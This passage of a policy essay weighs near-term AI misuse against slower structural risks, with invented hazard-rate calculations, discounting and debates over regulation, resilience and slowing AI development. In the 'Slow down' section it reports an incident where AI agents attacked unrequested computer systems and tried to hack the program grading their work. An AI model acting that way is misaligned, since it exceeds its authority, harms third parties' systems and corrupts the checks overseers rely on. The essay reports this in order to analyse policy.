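Kasirzadeh considers the objection that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is much more tightly connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This reply is only partly convincing, because most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years, and the connections that spread harm also let undamaged countries send food, engineers and medicine. The example is a thought experiment with no assigned probability, and Kasirzadeh calls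 for computer simulations to test the idea. It is easier to believe a weaker version, in which accumulated damage makes an attack kill far more people without ending civilisation.

### When the remedy for one risk feeds the other

Barak's essay, published in July 2026, describes a conflict between controlling AI and distributing it widely. Limiting the best models to the government and a few trusted organisations makes it harder for terrorists to get them, but gives those few organisations power over everyone else. Wide access helps journalists and ordinary citizens keep a closer watch on the government, but it gives attackers the same help. Barak thinks neither extreme is likely to turn out well and wants restrictions that address specific, measurable risks. Barak works at OpenAI and so has an interest in wide access to AI, but the argument is still worth considering.

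Nuclear weapons raised the same problem. Hendrycks said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that fear of lone attackers creates pressure to centralise control of a technology, as countries did with uranium. Barak writes on Windows on Theory that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entrenched the countries that had already tested a bomb. He accepts that this was worth it for nuclear weapons but doubts that the same reasoning applies to AI, which has far more peaceful uses.

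The conflict is sharper in cybersecurity than in biology. In cybersecurity, wide access helps defenders too, because every hospital and company has its own systems to repair. Barak would put at least as much effort into helping defenders as into blocking attackers. Most people could not use an expert virology tutor for defense, so keeping dangerous biological knowledge from them has little downside. Hendrycks suggests giving models with that knowledge only to medical researchers.

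Restrictions also become less effective as open models catch up, and the Stimson Center expects an open model as capable as Mythos within a year. It argues that governments should focus on making computer systems more resilient, and notes that the Trump administration has instead proposed cutting $700 million from the budget of the cybersecurity agency CISA. Still, it accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos, because early users could fix flaws in their own systems first.

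| Measure | Effect on misuse | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict the best models to trusted organisations | Delays attackers until open models catch up | Large increase |
| Release the best models openly | Helps attackers and defenders | Decrease |
| Give dangerous biological knowledge only to approved researchers | Makes an attack harder | Small increase |
| Monitor users for signs of an attack | Deters and catches attackers | Depends on who controls the data |
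| Stockpile protective equipment and watch for pathogens | Reduces deaths from an attack | Almost none |

The last row comes from Hendrycks, who pointed out on the podcast that some defences against misuse need little or no centralisation. Governments can invest in personal protective equipment and monitor waterways for early signs of a pathogen without deciding who may use AI. Both measures would also help in a natural pandemic, so the money isn't wasted if no attack comes. However, they do more to limit the damage from an attack than to prevent one, and they don't protect against hacking.

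Monitoring is a harder case. Barak imagines a North Korean intelligence officer who wants to use an American model for something illegal. If the model can only refuse, the officer may as well try, but the risk that monitoring will expose the whole plan is a much stronger deterrent. To protect privacy, Barak would have AI systems do the monitoring under strict rules about what they may report, with no human access to the data. That could work well, but whoever writes the rules would have considerable power, so part of the problem of control would remain.

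### What is left of the division by date

An example shows why Clarke and Whittlestone rejected the question of what share of existential risk is structural. Suppose a race raises the yearly chance that a dangerous model leaks from 10% to 30%, and a leaked model leads to a catastrophic attack 2% of the time. The risk of such an attack is then 0.6% a year. Ending the race would cut that risk by two-thirds, to 0.2%, and removing every willing attacker would cut it to zero. The risk can't be divided between the two causes, because their shares would add up to 167%.

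Adding up separate forecasts can also mislead, because the risks will tend to rise together. A race to AGI makes misuse, war and accumulative catastrophe all more likely. *Against racing to AGI* describes these risks as independent, which is true in the sense that solving one doesn't solve the others.

An attack in 2027 could also start a secret race that would otherwise have begun in 2032 or not at all. Anyone who expects a major attack soon therefore has some reason to expect structural harm sooner too.

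Dividing the risks by date still works for people who can't change one of them. A hospital's head of security can't slow the race between AI companies and has to plan for the attacks of the next two years. The division is more likely to mislead governments and AI companies, because their decisions affect both risks. For example, a government that deals with misuse first by keeping the best models to itself could make the next two years safer but increase structural risk over the following eight.

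The evidence on how strongly each kind of risk worsens the other is mostly scenarios and single cases. How quickly this happens is somewhat clearer. A company can rush out a model within weeks, and a government can order one offline within hours, but a society takes years to lose the trust and skills it needs to recover from an attack. A two-year forecast of misuse can therefore treat society's resilience as roughly fixed, but it has to account for changes in how rival companies and states behave. A ten-year forecast has to account for changes in both.

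## How can risks with different timescales be compared in numbers?

Comparing a danger of the next two years with a danger of the next ten requires the probability of catastrophe in each year. The expert surveys don't give yearly probabilities for misuse and structural risk, but hypothetical numbers can show how the comparison works and which assumptions it depends on.

### From yearly risk to total risk

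The hazard rate is the probability that a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the probability of at least one catastrophe within a period. To calculate it, multiply the chances of getting through each year and subtract the result from 1:

cumulative risk = 1 − ∏(1 − h_t)

where h_t is the hazard rate in year t and ∏ means "multiply together for every year". With a hazard of 10% a year for two years, the chance of getting through both is 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so the cumulative risk is 19%. Adding the two rates gives 20%, which is close enough. Over ten years, though, adding would make a catastrophe certain, when the correct figure is 65%.

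The same method works for shorter periods. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of how fast to develop AI, measures time in months. A hazard of 0.01 a month gives a risk of about 11% over a year.

### A worked example

Suppose misuse has a hazard of 2% a year for two years and 1% a year after that, because defences improve. Suppose also that structural risk has a hazard of 0.2% a year for two years and 2% a year after that, because people come to depend on AI. All four rates are invented, and the example treats each risk as if the other didn't exist.

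| Time horizon | Cumulative risk from misuse | Cumulative risk from structural causes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 2 years | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 5 years | 6.8% | 6.3% |
| 6 years | 7.7% | 8.1% |
| 10 years | 11.4% | 15.3% |

Misuse risk is ten times as large as structural risk over two years, but structural risk is about a third larger over ten years. The structural total overtakes the misuse total between years five and six.

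The yearly rates cross much earlier, at the start of year three. By then misuse has a cumulative lead of 3.6 percentage points, and structural risk closes that gap by only about one point a year. In year four, it would therefore be correct to say both that structural causes are now the greater danger and that misuse has been the greater danger over the period so far.

### How bad, and for how long

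A probability doesn't measure how bad a catastrophe would be, so the usual correction is to multiply probability by severity and compare expected losses. If a structural catastrophe is ten times as bad as a misuse catastrophe, the expected losses are already equal at two years, since 0.4% × 10 is 4%. Over ten years, the expected structural loss is about 13 times as large as the misuse loss. But if the misuse catastrophe is a third worse than the structural one, the expected losses are about equal even at ten years.

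A loss that is smaller each year can be larger in total if it lasts longer. Suppose an attack costs the world 20% of its income for five years, after which income recovers. The total loss is one year's income. If a small group instead takes permanent control of AI and leaves everyone else 10% poorer for a century, the total is ten years' income, or ten times as much, although the loss in any one year is half as large.

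Irreversibility matters a great deal in these comparisons. *High risk, low reward*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, begins with the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Parfit thought extinction would be many times worse because it would leave no survivors to rebuild over the following centuries.

Malicious use can also cause irreversible harm, and structural harm can be temporary. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be as irreversible as the worst outcome of an arms race, while a financial collapse that nobody intended might be over in three years. The severity factor should therefore depend on the particular catastrophe, because a single factor for "structural risk" would mostly reflect which scenario someone had in mind.

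### Adding the time a remedy takes

So far the example compares only the dangers. A government deciding where to put its effort also needs to know what that effort would achieve and when.

Suppose one remedy immediately halves the hazard from misuse, perhaps by closing an obvious gap in the screening of DNA orders. Another remedy halves the hazard from structural risk, but only after five years of negotiation. The table gives the cumulative risk over ten years, and its last column is calculated from unrounded figures.

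| | No remedy | Start now | Start in two years | Added risk from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 11.4% | 5.8% | 7.7% | 1.9 points |
| Structural risk | 15.3% | 10.9% | 12.6% | 1.8 points |

Delaying the remedy by two years adds almost the same amount of risk in both cases, even though the risk from misuse is ten times the structural risk during those two years. Each delay removes two years of protection, years one and two for misuse and years six and seven for structural risk. In each of those four years, the remedy would have cut the hazard by one percentage point.

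So reducing the larger near-term risk is not necessarily the better use of near-term effort. If structural catastrophes are also several times worse, starting the structural remedy now is clearly the better choice, provided that the two remedies cost the same. An official who expects to leave office in two years would see it differently, because within that time the misuse remedy cuts the risk from 4% to 2% and the structural remedy does nothing.

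### Changing one assumption at a time

These results come from made-up numbers, so it is useful to know how far each number would have to move to change the answer. Each row of the next table changes one assumption and keeps the rest fixed.

| Change | Misuse over ten years | Structural risk over ten years | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4% | 15.3% | Between years 5 and 6 |
| Early misuse hazard is 4% instead of 2% | 15.0% | 15.3% | Between years 9 and 10 |
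| Misuse hazard stays at 2% | 18.3% | 15.3% | Never |
| Structural hazard rises to only 1% | 11.4% | 8.1% | Never |
| Structural hazard rises after five years instead of two | 11.4% | 10.5% | Between years 10 and 11 |

Doubling the early misuse hazard delays the crossover by about four years but doesn't prevent it. The hazards after the second year matter more. If defences fail to improve, or if structural risk levels off at 1%, misuse remains the larger risk permanently. With the other numbers fixed, structural risk is larger at ten years only if its later hazard is above about 1.45% a year. Nobody can measure a hazard that precisely, so the claim that structural risk is larger over a decade has much less support than it appears to have in a table.

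The speed of AI progress could also change the rates. Following Nick Bostrom, Gan distinguishes state hazard from step hazard. State hazard comes from having a model of a certain ability in the world, so it builds up over time. Step hazard comes from moving to a more capable model, so it depends on how far AI advances, not how long that takes. Gan applies this distinction only to loss of control, but it is useful for other risks too. The danger that someone misuses a model already on the internet looks like state hazard, while the danger of rushing out each new generation looks more like step hazard.

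If the structural risk in the example is all step hazard and AI progress doubles in speed after the second year, the structural risk rises from 2% to about 4% a year, and the crossover comes between years three and four. Slower progress lowers the yearly rate, but it reduces the total risk of reaching a given level of AI only if people use the extra time to make it safer. A fair assessment of a slowdown would also have to include the misuse risk that builds up in the meantime, which is roughly two percentage points for two more years at 1% a year.

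The cost of waiting responds to different assumptions from the crossover:

| Change | Added risk from waiting two years on misuse | Added risk from waiting two years on structural risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Structural remedy works at once | 1.9 points | 0.2 points |
| Structural remedy takes eight years | 1.9 points | 1.7 points |
| Structural remedy cuts the hazard by a tenth instead of half | 1.9 points | 0.3 points |
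| Misuse remedy takes two years | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |

Work on the structural remedy is urgent because the remedy needs a long time to take effect. If it worked at once, delaying it by two years would lose protection only against a very small hazard, so there would be little reason to hurry.

With an eight-year lead time, waiting still loses 1.7 points, but that is now all the remedy could have achieved within the decade. The lead time is also eight years if the remedy takes five years and each catastrophe becomes unavoidable three years before it happens.

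The fourth row is probably the strongest objection to starting with structural risk. It is very generous to assume that an international agreement would halve the hazard. If the agreement cuts the hazard by a tenth instead, delaying work on misuse does more than five times as much harm as delaying work on structural risk.

### Tractability and neglectedness

How much a remedy achieves for a given effort is its tractability. Neglectedness is how little work others are doing, or will do, on the same problem. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, put both into one short formula:

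value of extra work = chance of facing the risk × chance that the extra work solves it

The second term is hard to estimate when nobody knows how difficult a problem is. For such problems, Cotton-Barratt assumes that the chance of success rises with the logarithm of total effort, so each doubling of effort adds the same amount to that chance. Going from $10 million to $20 million helps as much as going from $1 billion to $2 billion. Other things being equal, an extra dollar is therefore worth a hundred times as much on a problem with $10 million in funding as on one with $1 billion.

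It makes sense to favour risks that may come early, because they will receive less total work and each extra hour therefore counts for more. Only people alive now can work on a danger that arrives in five years, while people not yet born will also be able to work on one that is forty years away.

Cotton-Barratt tried this method on AI, comparing a scenario in which roughly human-level AI arrived within 20 years with one in which it took 20 to 70 years. He used median estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. They put the early scenario at 0.22 times as likely as the late one. But an extra unit of work was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario, and the late scenario would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable as extra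 work on the late one.

That calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much work others do later. Cotton-Barratt's other model instead assumes that each field grows exponentially from the work already done in it. The comparison then depends on how much work each problem has received so far. By the median estimate, the late scenario had already received three times as much work as the early one, so the result is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, which makes work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt called the models quite crude and expected the truth to lie somewhere between them.

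The estimate of 0.22 now looks too low. In March 2026 Toby Ord put the median date for AI that transforms the world at 2038, in *Broad Timelines*, an essay for Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI. On a forecast like that, Cotton-Barratt's two scenarios are about equally likely. With a ratio of 1 and the other estimates unchanged, the early scenario comes out ahead in both models, by factors of 15 and 3.

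The formula is harder to apply to misuse and structural risk. It assumes logarithmic returns, which fit a research problem that the next good idea might solve. But a treaty between rivals may achieve almost nothing until the last important country signs, and then a great deal. Cotton-Barratt warns that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change the conclusions.

### Whether to wait and learn

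In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord explained that people see the distant future less clearly than the near future. Someone might spend a decade making one kind of AI safer and then find that the danger lay elsewhere, or that ordinary researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord thought research this specific might be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early.

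Other work benefits from an early start. Changing a bad course helps more the sooner it happens, and so does training people or recruiting colleagues who will recruit others. Some projects also need an early start because their stages must happen in order. This seems to be true of negotiating a treaty, building the means to verify it and bringing it into force.

We can use the worked example to compare acting now with waiting. Suppose there are two possible remedies for structural risk, only one of them works, and two years of study will show which. Starting the right one now cuts the ten-year risk by 4.4 points, and starting it in two years cuts it by 2.6. A government that picks one at random now, and can't switch later, cuts the risk by 2.2 points on average, which is less than the 2.6 it would get by waiting. It should act now only if it is at least 59% sure of its choice.

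But if the government can switch after two years, an immediate guess gains 3.5 points on average, which beats waiting. Waiting is most valuable when a wrong start is hard to undo, and it has no value if nobody learns anything in the two years. Ord's 2026 essay argues that uncertainty about when transformative AI will arrive is unlikely to clear up until the technology is almost here. If that is right, a government can't reasonably wait for certainty before acting, just as a mayor can't if the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year.

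Ord also defends slow projects in the same essay. He gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a project that takes five years to produce results keeps about 80% of its expected value. That loss is modest if the project is several times better than a quicker one.

Another reason to leave some of the work for later is that AI may be able to do it. The forum discussion *Which questions can't we punt* points out that futures where this help doesn't arrive in time look significantly worse, but it leaves open whether effort now achieves more in those futures. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* models when funders should spend and concludes that they should probably be spending more now. It names the FTX Foundation as a major funder, so its assumptions about the available money predate that foundation's collapse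 in 2022.

Researchers and funders may do the most good by planning for different timelines. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, finds that researchers who can start immediately can probably do most to prevent an AI takeover if AI research becomes fully automated soon. It finds that funders can do more if full automation takes until about 2035, because new organisations need time before they can use large sums well. For problems such as extreme concentration of power, the note favours preparing for timelines of more than ten years.

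### Discounting later losses

Governments usually give less weight to costs and benefits that come later. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, which British officials use to appraise projects, sets a discount rate of 3.5% a year for the first 30 years. At that rate, a loss in year ten counts for about 71% of the same loss today.

At that rate, waiting two years in the worked example loses 1.8 points instead of 1.9 for misuse, and 1.4 instead of 1.8 for structural risk. This shifts the comparison slightly towards misuse. Discounting has a larger effect on severity. The century-long loss is ten times as bad as the five-year one without discounting, but about three times as bad at a constant 3.5%.

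Whether 3.5% is the right discount rate depends on its components. Two percentage points are included because people are expected to be richer in the future, so an extra pound will matter less to them. Another half a point is for pure time preference, which HM Treasury describes as impatience to have benefits now. The research centre CETEx wants this half point set to zero, arguing that favouring present generations over future ones is hard to justify morally.

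The remaining point is an allowance for catastrophic and systemic risk. A calculation that already includes yearly hazards should leave out most of this allowance to avoid counting the same danger twice.

The expectation that people will grow richer also fits catastrophes poorly, because catastrophes leave people poorer. *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (Freeman and Groom, 2026), an independent report for the Treasury, recommends a standard discount rate of 3%, but 1.5% for projects that insure against severe harm to society. Its examples are pandemic preparedness and counter-terrorism, both of which defend against misuse. An agreement to restrain an arms race could qualify for the lower rate by the same reasoning, but its supporters would have to persuade the Treasury.

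The risk of extinction can make people discount the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show that families can make up for individual deaths by having children, but not for the end of the species. In their model, a population of constant size that faces a 2% yearly chance of extinction discounts the future by 2% a year. They conclude that a higher risk of extinction gives people less incentive to invest in preventing it.

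That conclusion needs qualifying because prevention also lowers the hazard that made people impatient. A greater threat shortens the future that prevention could save, but it also means that prevention can remove more danger.

### Does later danger make survival worth less?

In the simplest model in *High risk, low reward*, those two effects cancel exactly. Every century is worth the same amount, v, and carries the same risk of extinction, r. The expected value of the future is v(1 − r)/r, or four centuries' worth if r is 20% and almost a thousand if r is 0.1%. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v, whatever r is. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk is 20% or 2%.

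Thorstad concludes from this and several more complicated models that if the risk of extinction stays high, surviving this century is worth much less than it seems, because humanity would probably die out soon afterwards. This is surprising because people who think extinction is likely tend to think that preventing it has astronomical value.

Reducing risk now is worth much more if the danger is brief and lasting safety follows, a scenario Thorstad calls the time of perils. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should spend heavily on getting through it. If they faced the same chance every day for a year, they would almost certainly die whatever they did, so they would have less reason to spend on surviving the first weekend. With a 20% risk per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16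 centuries of human life, but it is worth less than half a century if the dangerous period lasts 20 centuries.

Thorstad doubts arguments that safety will follow, such as those based on growing wisdom or space settlement, but leaves aside the argument that advanced AI will end the danger. A forum reply, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, objects that a constant yearly rate suits asteroids and nuclear war better than superintelligence, which may be a transition that people either survive or don't. Thorstad has granted that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong time of perils can restore astronomical value on many assumptions, but answers that this argument is one of several, each of which lowers the estimated value by some orders of magnitude.

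The debate affects how much to spend on reducing misuse and structural risk overall more than which to put first. If the example's later annual hazards of 1% and 2% continued forever and either catastrophe meant extinction, humanity could expect to last about 33 more years. If the combined hazard fell to 0.1% after the decade, humanity could expect about 1,000 more years, provided it survived until then. Preventing a pandemic now and permanently reducing structural risk therefore each make the other more valuable.

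Pessimism moves the earlier danger slightly up the ranking. Preventing extinction in year one instead of year six gains five years, which is about 15% of 33 years but only 0.5% of 1,000.

Treating each risk alone also exaggerates what either remedy achieves. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) lists ignoring background risk as a common error, because people saved from one catastrophe may still die in another. If the two risks in the example are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in ten years is 24.9%, not the 26.6% given by adding them. Delaying either remedy by two years then lowers the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by 1.6 percentage points, so the small difference between the remedies disappears.

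### What invented numbers are good for

One objection to this arithmetic is that it makes guesses look more reliable than they are. If each hazard rate in the example could be three times too high or too low, the ten-year risk could be anywhere from 4% to 31% for misuse and from 5% to 40% for structural risk. These ranges overlap so much that the difference between 11.4% and 15.3% is too small to show which risk is larger.

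Expert estimates vary too widely to settle the comparison. Combining the lowest estimates that Cotton-Barratt collected makes work on the early scenario about an eighth as valuable as work on the late one, while combining the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. The form of the model can also be wrong, since assigning a probability to each year fits a sudden attack much better than a slow loss of influence that has no date.

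Those who use numbers can reply that people who rank these risks in words make the same guesses without showing them. Gan says the numbers in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* "are not estimates". They follow from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI development goes at full speed. The model adds a threshold to these judgments. In the model, a regulator cannot promise both a low monthly risk and at most a year's delay if safety research is less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. Someone who rejects the 75% can still see that the productivity of safety research determines whether a regulator can promise both.

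The worked example can also help people find the source of a disagreement. Two people who disagree about whether structural risk is larger than misuse risk over a decade can check whether they disagree about the structural hazard after the second year or about whether defences against misuse will improve. Two people who disagree about what to start now may agree on every hazard rate, but one may think a treaty would take five years and halve the danger while the other thinks it would barely reduce the danger.

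## What should be done first, and by whom?

What to do first depends on how large each risk is, which remedies work, and who can carry them out. Some people want governments to start by regulating the dangers that tests can already detect. Others would start by curbing competition, strengthening society's defences, or slowing AI development so that everything else can catch up. Most supporters of one approach also want some of the others, so much of the dispute is about what should come first and whom to trust.

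### Regulate what tests can find

In his June 2026 policy essay, Amodei argued for binding rules on the dangers that are emerging now. A qualified third party would test any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model only for posing an unacceptable risk in one of these areas. Amodei compared this to aviation, where regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft.

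Amodei also explains that Anthropic didn't ask for such rules earlier because he thinks AI laws written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. His reasoning reflects the Collingridge dilemma, which the technology scholar David Collingridge described in 1980. People can't easily foresee a technology's effects while it is new, or control them once they are visible. In 1905 hardly anyone could have predicted what cars would do to cities. By 1960 the effects were plain, but millions of people lived where they couldn't get to work without a car.

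The best reason for this approach is that lawmakers can write a precise rule once they know what to measure. The strongest objection comes from the second half of the dilemma. Waiting until a danger is clear works fairly well for hacking, which shows up quickly, but badly for structural harm, which may become obvious only when companies and ministries can no longer manage without AI. Testers also can't detect an arms race by examining a model.

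Amodei's essay covers some structural problems and proposes wage insurance, income support and rules for autonomous weapons. He also warned that governments might need much stronger measures "perhaps relatively soon". Three months later he called for a slowdown. If a later danger can become a present one within a few months, while Congress takes years to act, much of the preparation has to start now.

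### Deal with the race first

The case for addressing competition first is that it makes many other dangers worse, from rushed safety tests to armies that hand decisions to machines. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, calls the present race for market share and investors' money a recipe for the worst possible outcomes. He thinks regulation can change this by changing what is profitable.

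However, "dealing with competition" can mean either reducing it or protecting it. Many safety researchers want rival companies to agree to slow down together, but antitrust law exists largely to stop rivals from making agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the big AI companies' request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. A merger of all the leading companies would end the race between them, but it would also give a few people enormous power. The sensible approach is to limit what companies may compete on. AI companies could compete under common safety rules, just as builders compete on price and design under a common fire code.

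The main objection is that nobody has a reliable way to do this between countries. In the worked example, a treaty that cut the structural hazard by only a tenth was much less urgent than a good defence against misuse. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) suggests an easier first step, which is to question the fear behind the race. Leaders who fear defeat less will accept less risk to avoid it. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter.

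Amodei believes that competition can also raise standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. There is some evidence for this "race to the top". In September, Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that OpenAI would do the same (Reece, *Pacing the frontier*, 2026).

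Giving evaluators access is a small burden on a company compared with slowing down. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to race toward superintelligence to lead the race to the top, and so encourages others to run both races. This is a bad trade if even the standards at the top are still far too low.

### Build defences that work either way

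Narayanan and Kapoor would start with resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that estimates of AI risk have no reliable basis, so policymakers should prefer measures that help even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call these "no regret" policies, and examples include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, technical expertise in government, support for a free press, and help for software developers who want to use AI to defend their products.

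Narayanan and Kapoor list some other measures that carry more risk. Promoting competition and open model releases would spread defensive tools and avoid reliance on a single company, but they concede that doing so might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

In their May 2026 follow-up essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Narayanan and Kapoor still expect AI to change the labour market slowly, but they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI. So even the best-known proponents of the slow-adoption argument don't extend it to misuse.

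They doubt that restricting models can provide much protection, since open-weight models follow closed ones within months. They also point out that the United States once restricted the export of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later dropped most of those controls, and encryption became the basis of online banking. For biology, they prefer screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find the gaps.

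Support for resilience extends beyond people who think AI is a normal technology. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls that premise "deeply wrong" but argues that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be correct, because the West must not slow its defences while its adversaries speed up their attacks.

Resilience helps most against attacks from outside. Its serious weakness is that it does much less against an AI system that escapes control within the company that built it. It can still help with dependence on AI. A hospital that practises running its wards without computers is better prepared for ransomware, and also for when its managers want to take decisions back from an AI system.

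The other weakness is that defences that would help on any timeline may not be ready when the danger arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that resilience requires legislators to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of organisations to act, whereas a president can restrict a company with one order. They see this as a reason to improve ordinary policymaking, but it is also a reason to expect that much of the work won't be finished within two years.

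### Slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei gave two reasons for a slowdown. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. The second was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

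That timescale is shorter than the usual one for misuse, although nobody would have intended the harm. Amodei therefore argues for slowing down mainly because of the risk of losing control of AI, which he says competition makes worse.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, AI companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access to their models, training methods and safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders such agreements. Third, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

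Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can now see in current models what might go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. The Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* opens with a broader case for a slowdown, which includes gaining time to improve security around biological laboratories. Slowing frontier AI development would delay new kinds of misuse, but it would not stop attackers from using models they have already downloaded.

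In November Amodei rejected a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He asked instead for a law that would require risk assessments, independent tests and embedded evaluators, and would allow models to be blocked if their abilities exceeded their safety. The law would also limit the speed of self-improvement by making companies wait, initially 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones.

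Anthropic immediately adopted a shorter version, with a 14-day wait. It delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommended and points to pressure from investors.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. The figures come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and are very uncertain.

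| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These estimates assume that companies keep to the waiting period throughout the acceleration. Even the longer wait would provide only a fraction of the year or two that Amodei wants.

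In the same model, the six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Yet Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because a six-week delay uses up half of a company's three-month lead while hardly slowing the technology. This is a strong argument for a rule that applies to everyone.

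Lifland thinks even a common American rule would fall far short, because making superintelligence safe will probably take many years. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter on Amodei's plan, Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. A country with that lead can't slow down for many years unless it also slows its rival. Lifland would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to reach an international deal. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has a good way to estimate that.

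Some researchers doubt that AI will soon improve itself. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the computer scientist Mark Riedl dismisses talk of self-improvement as a "hype train", and another critic says that more code written by AI shows only that the technology is helpful. That was a fair reply to figures about code, but it is weaker now that METR has found Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

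### Should a leading company set the pace?

Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but notes that it wasn't strong enough to delay Anthropic's IPO. In his view, the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was winning the race when Amodei wrote the essay, and the company can revise them whenever they hinder it.

Karpf is particularly sceptical about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it and they can face heavy fines. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the company's employees beside them earn, he expects them to apply for jobs there. If the company's investors pay them well, they aren't independent. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship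 with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it approved before Enron collapsed in 2001.

This is a strong objection to voluntary monitoring but a weaker one to slowing down, since a government could impose the same slowdown on Anthropic. Amodei's November proposals would address part of it by making evaluators and waiting periods compulsory, but they don't address Karpf's more basic complaint that an industry shouldn't design its own regulation. Lawmakers could treat the proposals as evidence of what a leading company considers feasible, then set stricter requirements.

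### Matching measures to their lead times

All four approaches require someone to start specific measures on a certain date. For each measure, it helps to ask how long it takes to work, which risk it reduces, whether it worsens the other risk, and what observation should lead people to expand it. The lead times below are rough estimates.

| Measure | Lead time | Reduces | Could worsen | Reason to do more |
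|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on models | Weeks to months | Misuse | Privacy, if companies watch users closely | Novices with AI clearly do better in a laboratory trial |
| Pathogen monitoring | Months for known germs, years for unknown ones | Harm from misuse and natural outbreaks | Almost nothing | Monitors miss a harmless test release |
| Testing laws | One to four years | Both risks, if tests cover automated research | Concentration of power, if officials play favourites | A company releases a model despite warnings from its own tests |
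| Limits on automated AI research | Days for a company, years for a law | Loss of control and the speed of the race | The position of cautious companies, if others ignore the limits | Evaluators' main estimate of the speed-up passes a figure set in advance |
| International agreements | Four to ten years | Both risks | Concentration of power, if the members shut others out | A trial shows that inspectors can detect cheating |

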